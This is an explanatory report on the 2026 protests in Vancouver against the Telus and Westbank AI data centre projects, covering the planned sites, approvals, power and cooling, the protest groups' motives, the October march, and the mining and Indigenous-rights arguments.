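# The October 2026 protests in Vancouver against AI data centres

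## What was to be built in Vancouver, and who decides?

In May 2026 Telus, a large Canadian telecommunications company, announced that it would open two AI data centres in Vancouver and expand another in Kamloops, a smaller city in the interior of British Columbia (B.C.). Its partner for the Vancouver buildings was Westbank, a local property developer. People first marched against the plan twelve days later. They marched again in early October, on a day of protest across Canada and the United States. Neither Vancouver project had the approvals it needed by then. Telus dropped out of both in November, and Westbank said it would continue with another partner.

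An AI data centre is a building full of computers that train or run AI models, together with the power supply and cooling those computers need. Training means adjusting a model on huge amounts of data until it does its job well, and running it means producing an answer each time someone asks for one. Both require vast numbers of simple calculations at the same time, usually on graphics processing units (GPUs). Telus calls its buildings "AI factories". According to BetaKit's *Steel, concrete, and code*, a news report on the announcement, these differ slightly from traditional data centres, which store and manage data, because they also train, tune and run models.

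A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and thousands of them in one room will overheat within minutes without enough cooling. Every increase in power therefore requires a matching increase in cooling. Power and cooling largely determine how much equipment a building can run, as the Vancouver news site Daily Hive explained in *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre projects* (2026). For this reason, the industry gives the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a rate of electricity use, more often than in square feet. Telus planned for about 60,000 GPUs on 150 MW, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the supporting equipment. That is nearly as much as two portable room heaters running day and night.

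Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water, which is effective but uses up the water. Telus proposed closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates, carrying heat away from the chips and releasing it elsewhere, so little water escapes. In Vancouver, the heat would go into district energy networks, whose pipes heat many buildings from a shared source. This works better in winter than in summer, when buildings need less heat. Kieran McConnell, the president of Creative Energy, the utility that runs the downtown network, told Phan Nay (2026), in *Vancouver's Growing Anti-AI Movement*, that a more conventional cooling system might have to remove surplus heat in "extreme scenarios".

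### The May announcement

In its press release of 11 May, Telus (2026) described a "cluster" of three sites. It had secured a first 85 MW from BC Hydro, the provincially owned electricity utility, and expected the cluster to pass 150 MW by 2032. It forecast $9 billion in economic value for B.C., more than 1,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. These are Telus's own projections, and in the small print it warned investors that regulatory decisions could change the outcome.

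| Site | Plan | Floor area (sq. ft.) | Opening date, as of May | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 West Georgia Street, downtown Vancouver | New ten-storey building above a steam plant | 400,000 | 2029 | 39 MW committed, perhaps 100 MW later |
| 111 East 5th Avenue ("M3"), Mount Pleasant, Vancouver | Conversion of an office building | 77,000 to 125,000, depending on the count | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | Up to 40 MW |
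| Kamloops | Expansion of a Telus data centre | 215,000 (existing centre) | Later in 2026 | 20 MW by the end of 2028 (a November figure) |

Westbank won approval in 2020 for a 17-storey office tower on the West Georgia site, next to the BC Place stadium, as Daily Hive recounted in *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties in Vancouver* (2026). After the office market weakened, the plan changed to a hotel and apartments on top of a data centre. The hotel and apartments were dropped early in 2026. Every version kept the steam plant underneath, from which Creative Energy heats more than 200 downtown buildings through 14 km of pipe. Westbank owns part of Creative Energy, so it had an interest in both the building that would give off the heat and the utility that would take it.

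Sources disagree on the size of M3, a 1977 office block that once housed part of the software company Hootsuite. Daily Hive gave 77,000 square feet over six storeys, and BetaKit gave 100,000. The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), a report to council by city planners, counted three storeys above ground and two below. Westbank had applied on the basis of about 89,000 square feet, but staff thought the true figure could be as high as 125,000, because two levels of underground parking would be filled with servers and machinery and would then count as floor area. Staff had to estimate because Westbank had not supplied detailed floor plans. Their larger figure is probably the better guide to the size of the data centre.

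Kamloops was the least new part of the package. Telus had said in April 2025 that its data centre there would become an AI factory, as local radio station 98.3 CIFM reported in *Telus Data Centre in Kamloops to operate as new AI Factory*.

Telus did not say in May how the 85 MW would be divided among the three sites. Westbank's rezoning application for M3 listed a load of up to 40 MW. For West Georgia, one of Westbank's partners, Allied Properties Real Estate Investment Trust, told its investors that BC Hydro had committed 39 MW, with a clear path to 50 MW and the potential for 100 MW, according to Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot*. If both figures are part of the same 85 MW, Vancouver would have taken almost all of it. The maximum load is less certain. *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres*, a Globe and Mail article (Galea and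 Castaldo, 2026), put the two Vancouver buildings alone at up to 163 MW, more than Telus's round figure for all three sites.

There are two main arguments for putting data centres in the middle of Vancouver, where tens of thousands of people live downtown and more than 30,000 live in Mount Pleasant. Ken Sim, the mayor at the time, argued in Telus's release that new AI applications would need "ultra-low latency", meaning very short delays, which only computers close to their users can offer. This is a fair argument for running some models nearby, but a weak one for training them, which can happen anywhere. The better argument is that data centres can supply heat to nearby buildings, since hot water and steam do not travel far. Telus said the heat would warm the equivalent of 150,000 homes. That figure assumes the full build-out of 150 MW, or one kilowatt per home all year round, and part of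 that capacity would be in Kamloops.

### What Ottawa offered

The federal minister for AI, Evan Solomon, announced the project with Telus under a programme called Enabling Large-Scale Sovereign AI Data Centres. "Sovereign" here means AI computing located in Canada and under Canadian control, though people disagree about how much control the term requires.

The programme grew out of the federal budget of November 2025, which gave Solomon a mandate to find promising projects and sign memoranda of understanding with the companies behind them. Between 15 January and 15 February 2026, his department, ISED, took proposals for data centres of more than 100 MW. The B.C. sites would exceed 100 MW only when combined, and only after their first phase. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres: Intake form* offered applicants only consideration for a "potential non-binding Memorandum of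 Understanding" to explore ways of getting a data centre built. The law firm Torys, advising would-be investors in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large-scale AI data centres* (2026), noted that the government had said little about how a memorandum would lead to actual support.

On the day of the announcement, the Government of Canada (2026) stated in its release that "no funding has yet been committed or distributed." The Logic, a business news outlet, reported that there was also no final deal and no word on the amount or terms of any future funding. Telus signed a memorandum at some point, according to Galea and Castaldo, but its terms were still not final when the company withdrew in November.

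The project had a minister's endorsement and a non-binding memorandum, but no announced federal money. In BetaKit's later headline, *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026), "government-backed" is true only in this weak sense. The project is easy to confuse with the similarly named AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, which Ottawa was running at the same time with budget money, and which opened for applications on 15 April. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as a national supercomputing system for researchers and innovators. Telus's Vancouver plan was not part of it.

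### Who controls what

No single government could approve the whole project, but several could hold it up.

City council decides through rezoning what an owner may build or run on a site, and city officials then issue the development and building permits. The relevant use in Vancouver's zoning by-law is "bulk data storage", which the city defines as storing information on working servers in an enclosed building. The definition contains nothing about AI or how much power the servers draw. The city also regulates noise from industrial sites, and its building by-law sets requirements for recirculating cooling water.

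The city has little authority beyond that, as its planners' answers to the public show. Staff told people worried about the grid or their electricity bills that supply and pricing were BC Hydro's responsibility. Others objected to the organisations that might rent the computers, and staff wrote that the city has no policy on local businesses "serving contentious clients".

The province and BC Hydro decide whether and when a large new customer gets electricity. BC Hydro said that it and the province were taking a "managed and phased approach" to these new loads to protect households (Daily Hive, *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus*, 2026). The provincial government favoured the plan. Its jobs minister, Ravi Kahlon, endorsed it in Telus's press release, saying that B.C. was directing its clean electricity to where it delivered the most value. The province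 also had a less visible form of control over the project, because delivering waste heat to a public network may need approval under B.C.'s Utilities Commission Act.

Metro Vancouver, the regional federation of municipalities, collects and treats drinking water and supplies it in bulk to its members. A data centre would connect to the city's mains and so deal with the city. For M3, city engineers concluded from a consultant's flow figures that the site needed no bigger water mains or sewers. The rezoning report did not address whether the region could spare the water in a dry summer.

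Ottawa sets national AI policy and can offer money, contracts or prestige, but it has no vote on a Vancouver rezoning.

### What was still missing in October

M3 was the further along of the two Vancouver sites. Its existing zoning does not allow data centres, so Westbank applied for a rezoning in September 2025. On 30 June 2026 city planners recommended that council approve it, with conditions. The law did not require a public hearing, because the proposal fitted the city's official development plan. Staff asked for one anyway because the public had sent 579 submissions, including 289 online comment forms, of which 275 were opposed. Council agreed on 14 July to hold the hearing on 23 July. On 21 July it voted unanimously to reverse that decision, which delayed the matter until after the October municipal election, as Daily Hive reported in *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until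 after Vancouver election* (2026).

When the October march took place, M3 had neither a rezoning nor a hearing date, and even if council approved the project, Westbank would still have conditions to meet. The toughest was that, before the rezoning could take legal effect, Westbank had to produce a study showing a workable way to deliver M3's waste heat to the Neighbourhood Energy Utility, the city's district heating system. Westbank would pay for the equipment. If the city's chief engineer found no viable path, the data centre use "must not be approved", and the rezoning would lapse. Telus had presented heat recovery as a feature of the design in May, but city staff were treating it as something the developer still had to prove.

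After that, the project needed a development permit, a building permit and a working heat connection before anyone could occupy the building. Westbank would need another zoning amendment if the floor area was as large as staff expected. Telus planned to open M3 at the end of 2026.

The West Georgia project was even further from approval. By late July Westbank had not filed an application for the new building. In the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818) Text Amendment* (2023), planners had recommended adding data storage to the site's permitted uses, and none of the six members of the public who commented opposed the proposal. But the amendment assumed the old 17-storey design, and the ten-storey data centre needed its own application whatever uses the by-law allowed. Crews were already working below ground on the enlarged steam plant, which a passer-by could have mistaken for construction of the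 data centre. In mid-November BetaKit reported that both Vancouver sites were still awaiting municipal decisions.

Kamloops is outside Vancouver's jurisdiction, and none of the matters before Vancouver's council affected it. Telus mentioned no outstanding approvals for Kamloops in its May release, though it mentioned none for Vancouver either.

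## Who started the protests, and why did people join?

Torin LaRocque was 18 and had never been to a protest when he set out to stop the Telus project. He had been following the spread of AI data centres in the United States. When he learned that two were planned for Vancouver, he decided that "if no one else was going to do it, someone had to", as he told The Martlet, a student newspaper in Victoria. He and a friend, Mary Easton, put up posters and posted on Instagram under the name no.ai.vancouver. Through this he met other worried residents, who helped him organise a march for 23 May, according to Phan Nay (2026), in *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?*

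Vancity Lookout (2026), a local news outlet, called LaRocque a university student but did not name the university. Daily Hive's *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) called him a student living in Vancouver, while Phan Nay placed him in North Vancouver, across the harbour. None of these reports confirms that he attended Capilano University, although its main campus is in North Vancouver and one account of the October march mentions its students.

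The group first appeared in the press as No AI Data Centres in Vancouver and by late June had become No AI Vancouver. LaRocque told The Martlet that it had grown to between 300 and 400 people. Guerric Haché, a 36-year-old organiser, often spoke for it.

### Two marches and a rally

On 23 May the marchers met at Waterfront Station, on the northern edge of downtown. They walked down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island, then on to City Hall. LaRocque spoke there, as did Emily Lowan, the leader of the provincial Green Party, and Solomon Yi-Kieran, a city council candidate for the Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE), a left-wing municipal party. CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026) described a crowd that "appeared to number in the hundreds". Daily Hive gave an unattributed estimate of 750, and Phan Nay later wrote of about 500.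 In July, Haché estimated 500 to 700. Organisers usually give the highest figure, but here they did not, which is a reason to trust their range.

The second march, on 27 June, went from the Vancouver Art Gallery over the Cambie Bridge to City Hall. Phan Nay estimated the turnout at nearly 1,000, and the organisers estimated it at 1,000 to 1,200. By the most cautious estimate, the crowd had grown by about a third in five weeks, but it may have doubled.

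Haché told Vancity Lookout that this time people in 13 other cities, from B.C. to New Brunswick, had coordinated demonstrations for the same day. Their local campaigns opposed projects in their own areas, some much bigger than Telus's. In Regina, the group No Data Centres on Treaty Land held its fourth protest against a 300 MW data centre that Bell, another telecommunications company, proposed to build just outside the city. Residents of Olds, a small town in Alberta, joined protests in Calgary, Red Deer and Edmonton. A company called Synapse wanted to build ten data centres in Olds, with a 1.4-gigawatt gas plant to power them. Kayla Piccinin, who lives about 130 metres from the site, said she was "not necessarily anti-AI" but did not want the plant near her home.

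The campaigns all complained that data centre projects were moving too fast. Anne Pasek, who studies data centres and climate politics at Trent University in Ontario, told Vancity Lookout that communities lacked the "information, processes and time" to weigh these projects.

The third event, on 26 July, was planned as a stationary rally outside the Art Gallery. Haché said in Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* (2026) that the group chose this format so people could meet each other and turn their attention to the municipal election on 17 October. The group hoped to show "a concrete electoral risk" to politicians who would not commit to a pause. Daily Hive expected hundreds of people. Lowan told The Martlet that numbers had grown consistently since the first protest, but she gave no figure for July. The group's schedule, in Ecosocialists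 Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*, listed the next march for 3 October, with speeches by election candidates beforehand.

### The allies

COPE was the group's most visible ally. Its candidates spoke at the marches, and it ran town halls and its own petition, which had more than 8,000 signatures by 10 July. Yi-Kieran told The Martlet that COPE was the first party to call for a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals until rules for data centres exist. That may be true of the city's parties, but on 23 May Lowan told reporters that the provincial Greens wanted one, while COPE's own councillor, Sean Orr, was trying to avoid a "kneejerk reaction". On 4 May, a week before Telus's announcement, BC Greens (2026) had asked the province to set up a People's Assembly on AI, citing AI's effects on labour and the arts, among other things.

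On 8 July, more than 100 people came to a meeting at the Russian Hall in East Vancouver. Alex Carson of No AI Vancouver told them that people "across the political spectrum" saw AI as a threat to humanity. Posters of Stephanie Allen, COPE's candidate for mayor, hung along the walls. COPE was willing to campaign on the protesters' issue, which was drawing crowds three months before an election.

Carson's claim of broad support is hard to check, since nobody seems to have surveyed the crowds. The politicians who spoke at City Hall in May came from the left, but there was some support elsewhere. In *Where Do Vancouver Parties Stand on AI?*, Hyslop (2026) put the question to the city's seven main parties and found that TEAM for a Livable Vancouver, the party of former councillor Colleen Hardwick, also backed a municipal moratorium.

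Eddy Pedreira, president of the Canadian Animation Guild, spoke after Carson at the Russian Hall. He had fought for protections against AI in his own workplace and told the audience that "with the united power of workers, it will be stopped." Daily Hive had also listed him as a speaker for the June march.

The Council of Canadians, a national advocacy group, played a smaller part. It published a toolkit on data centres, in which it counted five hyperscale ones (defined as those above 50 MW) operating in Canada and at least 96 in development.

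No AI Vancouver's online petition grew much faster than the marches did. It had about 1,400 signatures the day before the first march, nearly 14,000 a month later and more than 17,000 by 23 July. Signing takes only a minute, so the marches are better evidence of commitment. The petitions better indicate how far the news had spread, although people could sign both this one and COPE's, and the totals do not show how many signers lived in Vancouver.

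### Jobs and creative work

James Choi, a recent college graduate, told The North Star that he marched in May because he expected AI to "eliminate the entry-level positions and create greater wealth disparity". The outlet's article, *Protesters oppose new data centres in Vancouver*, noted that unemployment was 6.9 per cent and that Telus had offered voluntary severance to 700 workers early in the year. Other marchers told the reporter they feared a decline in human creativity. Their chants included "Fund people not AI".

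For many people in the movement, the worry about jobs was mainly a worry about art. Vancouver has large film and animation industries. In a release before the June march, quoted in Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026), No AI Vancouver said that companies had built AI through "blatant theft and distribution of countless copyrighted works", at the expense of artists, writers and filmmakers. In Kamloops the link was more local. Thompson Rivers University had suspended its visual arts programme, and a protester named Mourning told the student newspaper that the cuts had prompted a demonstration there, according to The Omega's *Stop the slop protest takes place in Kamloops* (2026). ("Slop" is a common word for low-quality material mass-produced with AI.)

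These objections are to what AI does, and stopping two buildings in Vancouver would do little to address them. An employer who wants to replace a junior illustrator can use a model that runs in Virginia or Quebec. The copyright complaint also concerned the companies that might rent Telus's computers more than Telus itself. But people can march to a data centre. Haché made this point to Daily Hive, calling the projects "a local, tangible symbol of democratic erosion".

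Another argument about jobs concerns the buildings themselves. Haché called AI data centres "dead weight to a city" because they employ fewer people than offices on the same land and bring fewer customers to nearby shops. This is plausible, since servers need few staff. But the comparison holds only if someone would rent the offices, and Westbank had already dropped its own plan for an office tower at West Georgia. A comparison with housing might have been stronger. Kareem Allam, the Vancouver Liberals' candidate for mayor, told Hyslop that building AI data centres in Mount Pleasant during a housing shortage "defies any sense of logic".

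Haché also told Daily Hive that federal investment meant the projects were costing taxpayers money before they produced any tax revenue. But Ottawa had announced no funding for the Telus project.

### Schools and privacy

In late spring, students aged 13 and over in Vancouver's public schools received accounts for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Hyslop reported that elected school trustees could ask questions about the plan but not vote on it, because the school board treats such matters as operational decisions for staff.

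By then some parents had already organised as PACES Vancouver (Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces), a chapter of a group that began in New York. In April, its newsletter *We Need a Pause on AI* (2026) launched a petition for a two-year pause on AI in classrooms across B.C., after an earlier petition with 350 signatures had failed to stop the school board's plans. Daily Hive listed parents from the group among the speakers for the July rally, and COPE took up a version of their cause. Partly out of concern for student privacy, COPE wanted the district to halt all student use of generative AI until there had been wider consultation.

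The disputes over Microsoft's chatbot and Telus's buildings came together because they arose within weeks of each other, and because people in both felt that someone had brought AI into their lives without asking. The chatbot had no direct connection with the buildings.

Privacy was the least settled of the objections. Some marchers told The North Star that they feared more surveillance. *AI for no one*, an article in the socialist Spring Magazine, argued that surveillance might be the largest threat, pointing to a federal bill that would mandate data collection and to plans for a US drug enforcement office in Vancouver. Telus, however, told Phan Nay that sensitive information would be safer in its system than abroad, because Canadian law would govern every layer, from the buildings to the data. Lowan doubted that a large corporation could deliver this. Both sides could be partly right, because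 keeping data in Canada may limit what foreign authorities can do with it but does not limit what Canadian authorities or Telus's customers can do.

In September COPE widened its demands to include the use of AI at city hall. Orr wanted privacy safeguards and a rule that elected officials and staff disclose "significant AI use", as Jäger reported in *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres* (2026). Mayor Ken Sim had given Orr an opportunity to raise the issue by saying at the May announcement that he had 11 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working in the background. Sim said he did not use them for city work.

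### Noise, heat and "bulk data storage"

People who lived near M3, the Mount Pleasant site, had more immediate concerns. Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks away, feared that the data centre would bring heat and the noise of industrial fans. Many people in her neighbourhood have no air conditioning. "We rely on open windows and open doors to our decks," she told Vancity Lookout. LaRocque was angry that the city had stopped handing out "cool kits", with spray bottles and cooling towels for extreme heat, while it considered data centres that he expected to make the city hotter.

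Telus promised soundproofing and planned to reuse the waste heat. But residents had to comment on the rezoning before anyone could say how loud or hot the site would be, because the city normally examines noise, cooling and backup power later, when a developer applies for a development permit.

Many had not known what the city was asking them about. Its early notices used the zoning term "bulk data storage". Haché called the material "very short and kind of vague", with no sign that the building would need much more electricity or cooling. One resident, who works in tech, first heard of the proposal from a city sign and thought the two-week comment period was too short. She asked Vancity Lookout not to print her name because she feared employers would punish workers who criticise AI.

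The city replied that it had followed its standard process, with public notices, published documents and a chance to comment before any decision. It probably had, but the label it gave residents could describe either a modest server room or an AI data centre drawing tens of megawatts. Many understood the difference only when Telus and a federal minister announced the project in May. The record supports this complaint better than any other the protesters made.

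Some people who liked AI also sympathized with the opponents. Kris Krüg, a photographer who runs a local AI industry network, uses AI in his own work and did not oppose the data centres, but he thought the opponents had valid concerns. "It's not an anti-AI story; it's an anti-blank-cheque story," he said in *‘We Want a Role’* (Phan Nay, 2026). Krüg wanted the public to have a real chance to bargain over the projects, and he called consultation that could not change a project "theatre".

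### A pause, or no AI data centres at all?

Some marchers opposed AI itself. "I hate AI," a woman named Kiana told Phan Nay on the June march. "There's nothing good about it." Her view was stronger than most people's, but most B.C. residents were also wary of AI. In a 2026 Simon Fraser University survey of 1,000 residents, 79 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, though six in ten had used it. Sixty-five per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, up from 56 per cent two years earlier.

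The movement never fully agreed on what it wanted. Its slogans and petitions called for no AI data centres, but its spokespeople usually asked for a temporary halt. LaRocque told Vancity Lookout that the group wanted construction to stop until people better understood the long-term effects. Haché wanted a pause on hyperscale projects until there were rules to manage their impact, give the public a say and ensure some benefit to the community. COPE's moratorium would last until governments had protected the environment, privacy, jobs and household bills. Yet Yi-Kieran, who argued for that moratorium, also urged people elsewhere not to let anyone "force these data centers through", which sounds more like a call to reject the projects than to pause them.

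In the summer of 2026, the difference between protesters who wanted rules and those who wanted nothing built hardly mattered. Telus planned to open M3 by the end of the year, so even a short pause would have ruined its schedule, and both groups could march together. The difference would matter once rules existed. Krüg might have been satisfied if a developer met a noise limit or paid for a heat connection, but no building standard would have satisfied Kiana, or an animator who believes that the AI models running inside were built on stolen work.

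The more moderate demand was for a pause on hyperscale projects. By the Council of Canadians' definition of a hyperscale data centre, that pause would have covered West Georgia but not M3, the project closer to approval. Telus told Phan Nay that M3 would draw up to 26 MW, and even the 40 MW in Westbank's application is below the Council's threshold. Haché may have been using "hyperscale" more loosely.

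## What happened in Vancouver in early October 2026?

No AI Vancouver planned its October march for Saturday the 3rd, two weeks before the municipal election. The best record of the day is the programme, which the group posted on Instagram on 1 October and Ecosocialists Vancouver republished. The day was to begin at 10 a.m. with an "art jam" at Jonathan Rogers Park, where people could make signs. Election candidates would speak at noon, and the march would leave at 1 p.m. and reach the Vancouver Art Gallery at 3 p.m. The organisers also promised a low-sensory tent for anyone who needed a break from the crowd.

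The park is in Mount Pleasant, a few blocks from M3. The marches in May and June had ended at City Hall, but this time politicians were to speak at the park before the march began. That suited a group that had been trying since July to influence the election. LaRocque told The Martlet that council's delay in dealing with M3 had turned data centres into an election issue. Some protesters had been thinking about the election from the start. Chants at the first march in May included "Evict Ken Sim", according to The North Star's *Proposed Telus AI infrastructure* (2026).

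The programme does not name the candidates. COPE's had spoken at earlier events and probably did so again, but that is a guess.

### Capilano students and the size of the crowd

According to one account, thousands of people joined students from Capilano University on the day, but the available coverage does not document that number or the students' role.

"Joined" suggests that the students led the march or at least formed a recognisable group within it, but No AI Vancouver's programme does not mention any university. Students could have marched behind a Capilano banner or turned up with everyone else. The phrase might even refer to LaRocque and his friends, if he studied at Capilano. The students' union and the student newspaper, the Capilano Courier, would be the obvious places to check.

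"Thousands" should mean at least 2,000 people, about twice the nearly 1,000 that Phan Nay estimated for June. Growth on that scale is possible, since the election was close and people in other cities were protesting on the same day, but the claim remains unconfirmed without an October estimate from a reporter or an organiser. A Sitka Media headline, "Protest against AI data centres in Vancouver draws hundreds", neither confirms nor contradicts the claim, because it does not identify the march and "hundreds" would fit May or June just as well.

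### The same weekend elsewhere

Protesters in different cities used different names for the day. No AI Vancouver called it the "International Day of Protest Against AI". In Regina, *Community rallies against the AI data centre* (Chiong, 2026) called it the National Day of Protest against AI data centres and reported demonstrations in several Canadian and US cities. The names differ on whether the protest was against AI itself or only the data centres, a disagreement also present within the Vancouver movement.

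It is unclear who first called for the day. Canadian groups had coordinated before. Vancity Lookout's *In cities across Canada hundreds gather* described the June march as part of a "national day of action". In the US, Washington AI Resistance organised its own statewide protest for Sunday 4 October. On its event page, *MORATORIUM NOW*, the group demanded a moratorium and "real regulation" of data centres and AI. Four of the events were in Seattle, including one at the University of Washington, according to KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026). The different names and dates suggest a loose network of local groups, each with its own plans for the weekend.

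In Regina, people gathered in front of city hall on the Saturday and marched around downtown. Construction of the hyperscale data centre they opposed was already under way, which put them in a weaker position than the Vancouver marchers. Chiong reported that they were still demanding transparency about the project.

On the Sunday, more than 100 people rallied outside Alberta's legislature in Edmonton. They complained that the provincial and federal governments were too permissive about AI data centres, according to *Anti-datacentre rally in Edmonton emphasizes Indigenous rights* (Appel, 2026). Edmonton's turnout is weak evidence of Vancouver's, since each city had its own campaign and its own project to oppose.

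### Profit, land and rivers

According to the account that put the Vancouver crowd in the thousands, the marchers said that Canada's push to catch up in AI put profit above Indigenous resources, critical minerals, fossil fuels and rivers. Critical minerals are those, such as copper or gallium, that a government considers economically important and at risk of short supply. The marchers were probably objecting to companies mining and burning more of these resources to build and power AI data centres, at the expense of rivers and Indigenous lands, although the account's wording implies that they wanted to protect fossil fuels.

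The available coverage doesn't quote the day's speeches or signs, so the exact wording is uncertain. The part about profit is plausible because people in the movement had been saying it for months. Three weeks before the march, COPE's Yi-Kieran said that local communities would bear the costs of the data centres while "tech bros and CEOs rake in the profits", as Jäger reported. In May, CP24 reported signs criticising the corporate interests behind AI. Other signs that day were about data centres' water use, and LaRocque told The North Star that he wanted the government to put more emphasis on people and the environment.

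None of these statements mentions Indigenous resources or critical minerals. The closest match comes from Edmonton, where Elder Taz Bouchier opened the rally with a land acknowledgement, a statement recognising the Indigenous peoples of a place. Bouchier then spoke about the water that might be used by Wonder Valley, an AI data centre proposed near Grande Prairie in northwestern Alberta. Bouchier connected this with the oil industry's plans to release treated tailings, the liquid waste from oil sands mining, into the Athabasca watershed. Bouchier said people lost sight of the value of water "when money came into play", and that money is "all these data centers are about".

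That short speech, as Appel reported it, covered most of the complaint attributed to the Vancouver marchers but did not mention minerals. Speakers in Vancouver may well have made similar connections, but the projects were very different. At 7.5 gigawatts, Wonder Valley would be 50 times the size of Telus's three B.C. sites combined, and the Vancouver buildings would stand on city land that was already developed, so an objection that is strong in northern Alberta could be much weaker in Mount Pleasant.

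## Do AI data centres take from Indigenous lands?

The complaint about Indigenous resources and critical minerals is about mining. AI data centres need chips, cables, transformers and cooling equipment, all of which are made from mined minerals. Many of the deposits lie on Indigenous lands, so, the argument goes, Indigenous communities live with the damage from mining while the profits go to technology companies and their investors.

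In an essay for Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, the peace activist Paik-Mander described AI as the latest episode in five centuries of outsiders taking Indigenous peoples' resources. She wanted opponents to block data centres "at every turn". The UBC Centre for Climate Justice's *AI and the Future of Extractive Politics* makes the more cautious argument that speculation about AI's benefits is speeding up resource extraction before researchers and regulators can catch up.

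A data centre can also affect Indigenous people directly, through the land and water it uses. This claim is much stronger for Wonder Valley in Alberta than for any data centre planned in Vancouver.

### From the mine to the data centre

Copper carries electricity through almost every part of a data centre, from the transformers to the power supplies inside the servers. It also conducts heat well, so manufacturers use it in the plates that cool the chips. B.C. has several large copper mines, including Highland Valley, an open pit near Kamloops. The mines crush their ore and separate out a copper-rich powder called concentrate. B.C. has no copper smelter, so ships take most of it to Asia, where smelters blend material from many mines and refine it into metal. Once the metal has been made into cable, nobody can tell which mine it came from. The copper in a Vancouver data centre might come from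 B.C., Chile or recycled appliances, but buying it would still add a little to world demand, which helps every copper mine.

Hardly anyone mines ore specifically for gallium. Refineries recover small amounts while turning bauxite, the ore of aluminium, into alumina, and China produces nearly all of the world's supply. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in chips that convert electricity efficiently from one voltage to another, and in the lasers that send data between servers along optical fibre. If AI companies want more gallium, more refineries would probably install equipment to recover it. Some bauxite mines are on Indigenous land, for instance in northern Australia, but they stay open because of demand for aluminium.

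Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the magnets of computer hard drives. *Is this a Just Transition?* (Awini, 2025), a report for the Indigenous-led group Sacred Earth Solar, put Canada's reserves and resources at about 15.2 million tonnes, among the largest in the world. But the report said Canada did not produce rare earths commercially, so any in Telus's servers would almost certainly have come from abroad.

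All three minerals are used in data centres, but the link between a data centre in Vancouver and a particular mine on Indigenous land in Canada is loose. It is also hard to say how much mining demand comes from AI. Awini's report is mainly about clean energy. It cites a forecast that demand for the minerals used in energy technologies will rise at least fourfold by 2040 if countries are to meet their climate goals, with especially fast growth for electric vehicles and batteries. One wind turbine uses about 500 pounds of rare earths. The report mentions data centres only in a long list of other uses, alongside drones, satellites and phones.

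The forecast dates from 2021, before the AI boom, so it can't show how much AI has added since. AI probably accounts for a small share of copper demand, because copper goes into nearly every building, vehicle and power line. Its share of gallium demand is probably larger, because that market is tiny and mostly for electronics. If a utility builds a transmission line to serve data centres, the copper counts as grid demand, although AI is the reason for it. Military demand also makes AI's share harder to work out, because a government may support a mine to supply weapons as well as computers.

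This is a problem for protesters who oppose AI data centres partly on environmental grounds. If mining on Indigenous land is a reason to reject a data centre, it is also a reason to reject an electric bus. Protesters can reasonably reply that copper is worth mining for buses but not for chatbots, but then they are objecting more to AI's value than to mining.

The part of the argument about land is well supported for Canada. According to Awini, most if not all of the country's critical minerals are on Indigenous territories. A territory is the area where a people has traditionally lived, hunted, fished and gathered. It is much larger than a reserve, which is land the government has set aside for a First Nation, and such territories take in most of the country. Nearly every Canadian mine is therefore on Indigenous territory, including mines that the local First Nation supports. A mine's location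 matters less than whether the people whose territory it is on had a real say and share in the proceeds.

### Consultation and consent

Canadian law requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples, but it does not generally require their consent. The duty to consult comes from section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. It falls on the Crown, meaning the federal and provincial governments and their agencies. The Crown must consider those rights before making any decision that could harm them, according to a Supreme Court passage quoted in the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board's *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026). The duty also applies to rights that a people has claimed but not yet proved in court.

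How much consultation the Crown owes depends on the strength of the right and the seriousness of the possible harm. A letter and a chance to reply may be enough for a minor effect, but the government may have to pay for studies and change the project if the effect is serious. The government can leave much of the work to the company, but it remains responsible for the result. If it has consulted properly and responded to the concerns, it can usually go ahead over a First Nation's objection.

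Courts do enforce the duty to consult. In May 2026 an Alberta judge ruled on a proposed referendum on leaving Canada, which would have affected two treaties. The judge found that the province had breached its duty by taking no steps to consult the First Nations concerned, according to OKT Law (2026), a firm that specialises in Indigenous law.

Free, prior and informed consent is a more demanding standard, set out in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Governments are to consult in good faith to obtain consent before approving a project that affects Indigenous lands or resources, including minerals and water. People must be free to refuse without pressure and must have the relevant facts before the decision. Governments tend to read this as a duty to seek consent, but many Indigenous leaders read it as a right to refuse a project.

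In 2019, B.C. became the first province to pass a law to implement the Declaration. Its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA) commits the province to bringing its laws into line with the Declaration, and lets the government make agreements under which certain decisions need an Indigenous government's consent. Parliament passed a similar law for federal matters in 2021, but Alberta has no equivalent.

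In December 2025 B.C.'s Court of Appeal gave the provincial law more force by ruling, in a case brought by the Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation, that the province's system for staking mining claims was inconsistent with the Declaration. *B.C.'s DRIPA drama, explained* (Waters, 2026) reported that Premier David Eby's attempts to change the law then caused outrage. According to the Canadian Press' *Elections BC allows petition bid for Indigenous law's repeal to proceed* (2026), Eby gave up in April on a plan to suspend the law, after strong opposition from First Nations leaders. In August a Conservative politician won approval in principle for a petition to repeal it.

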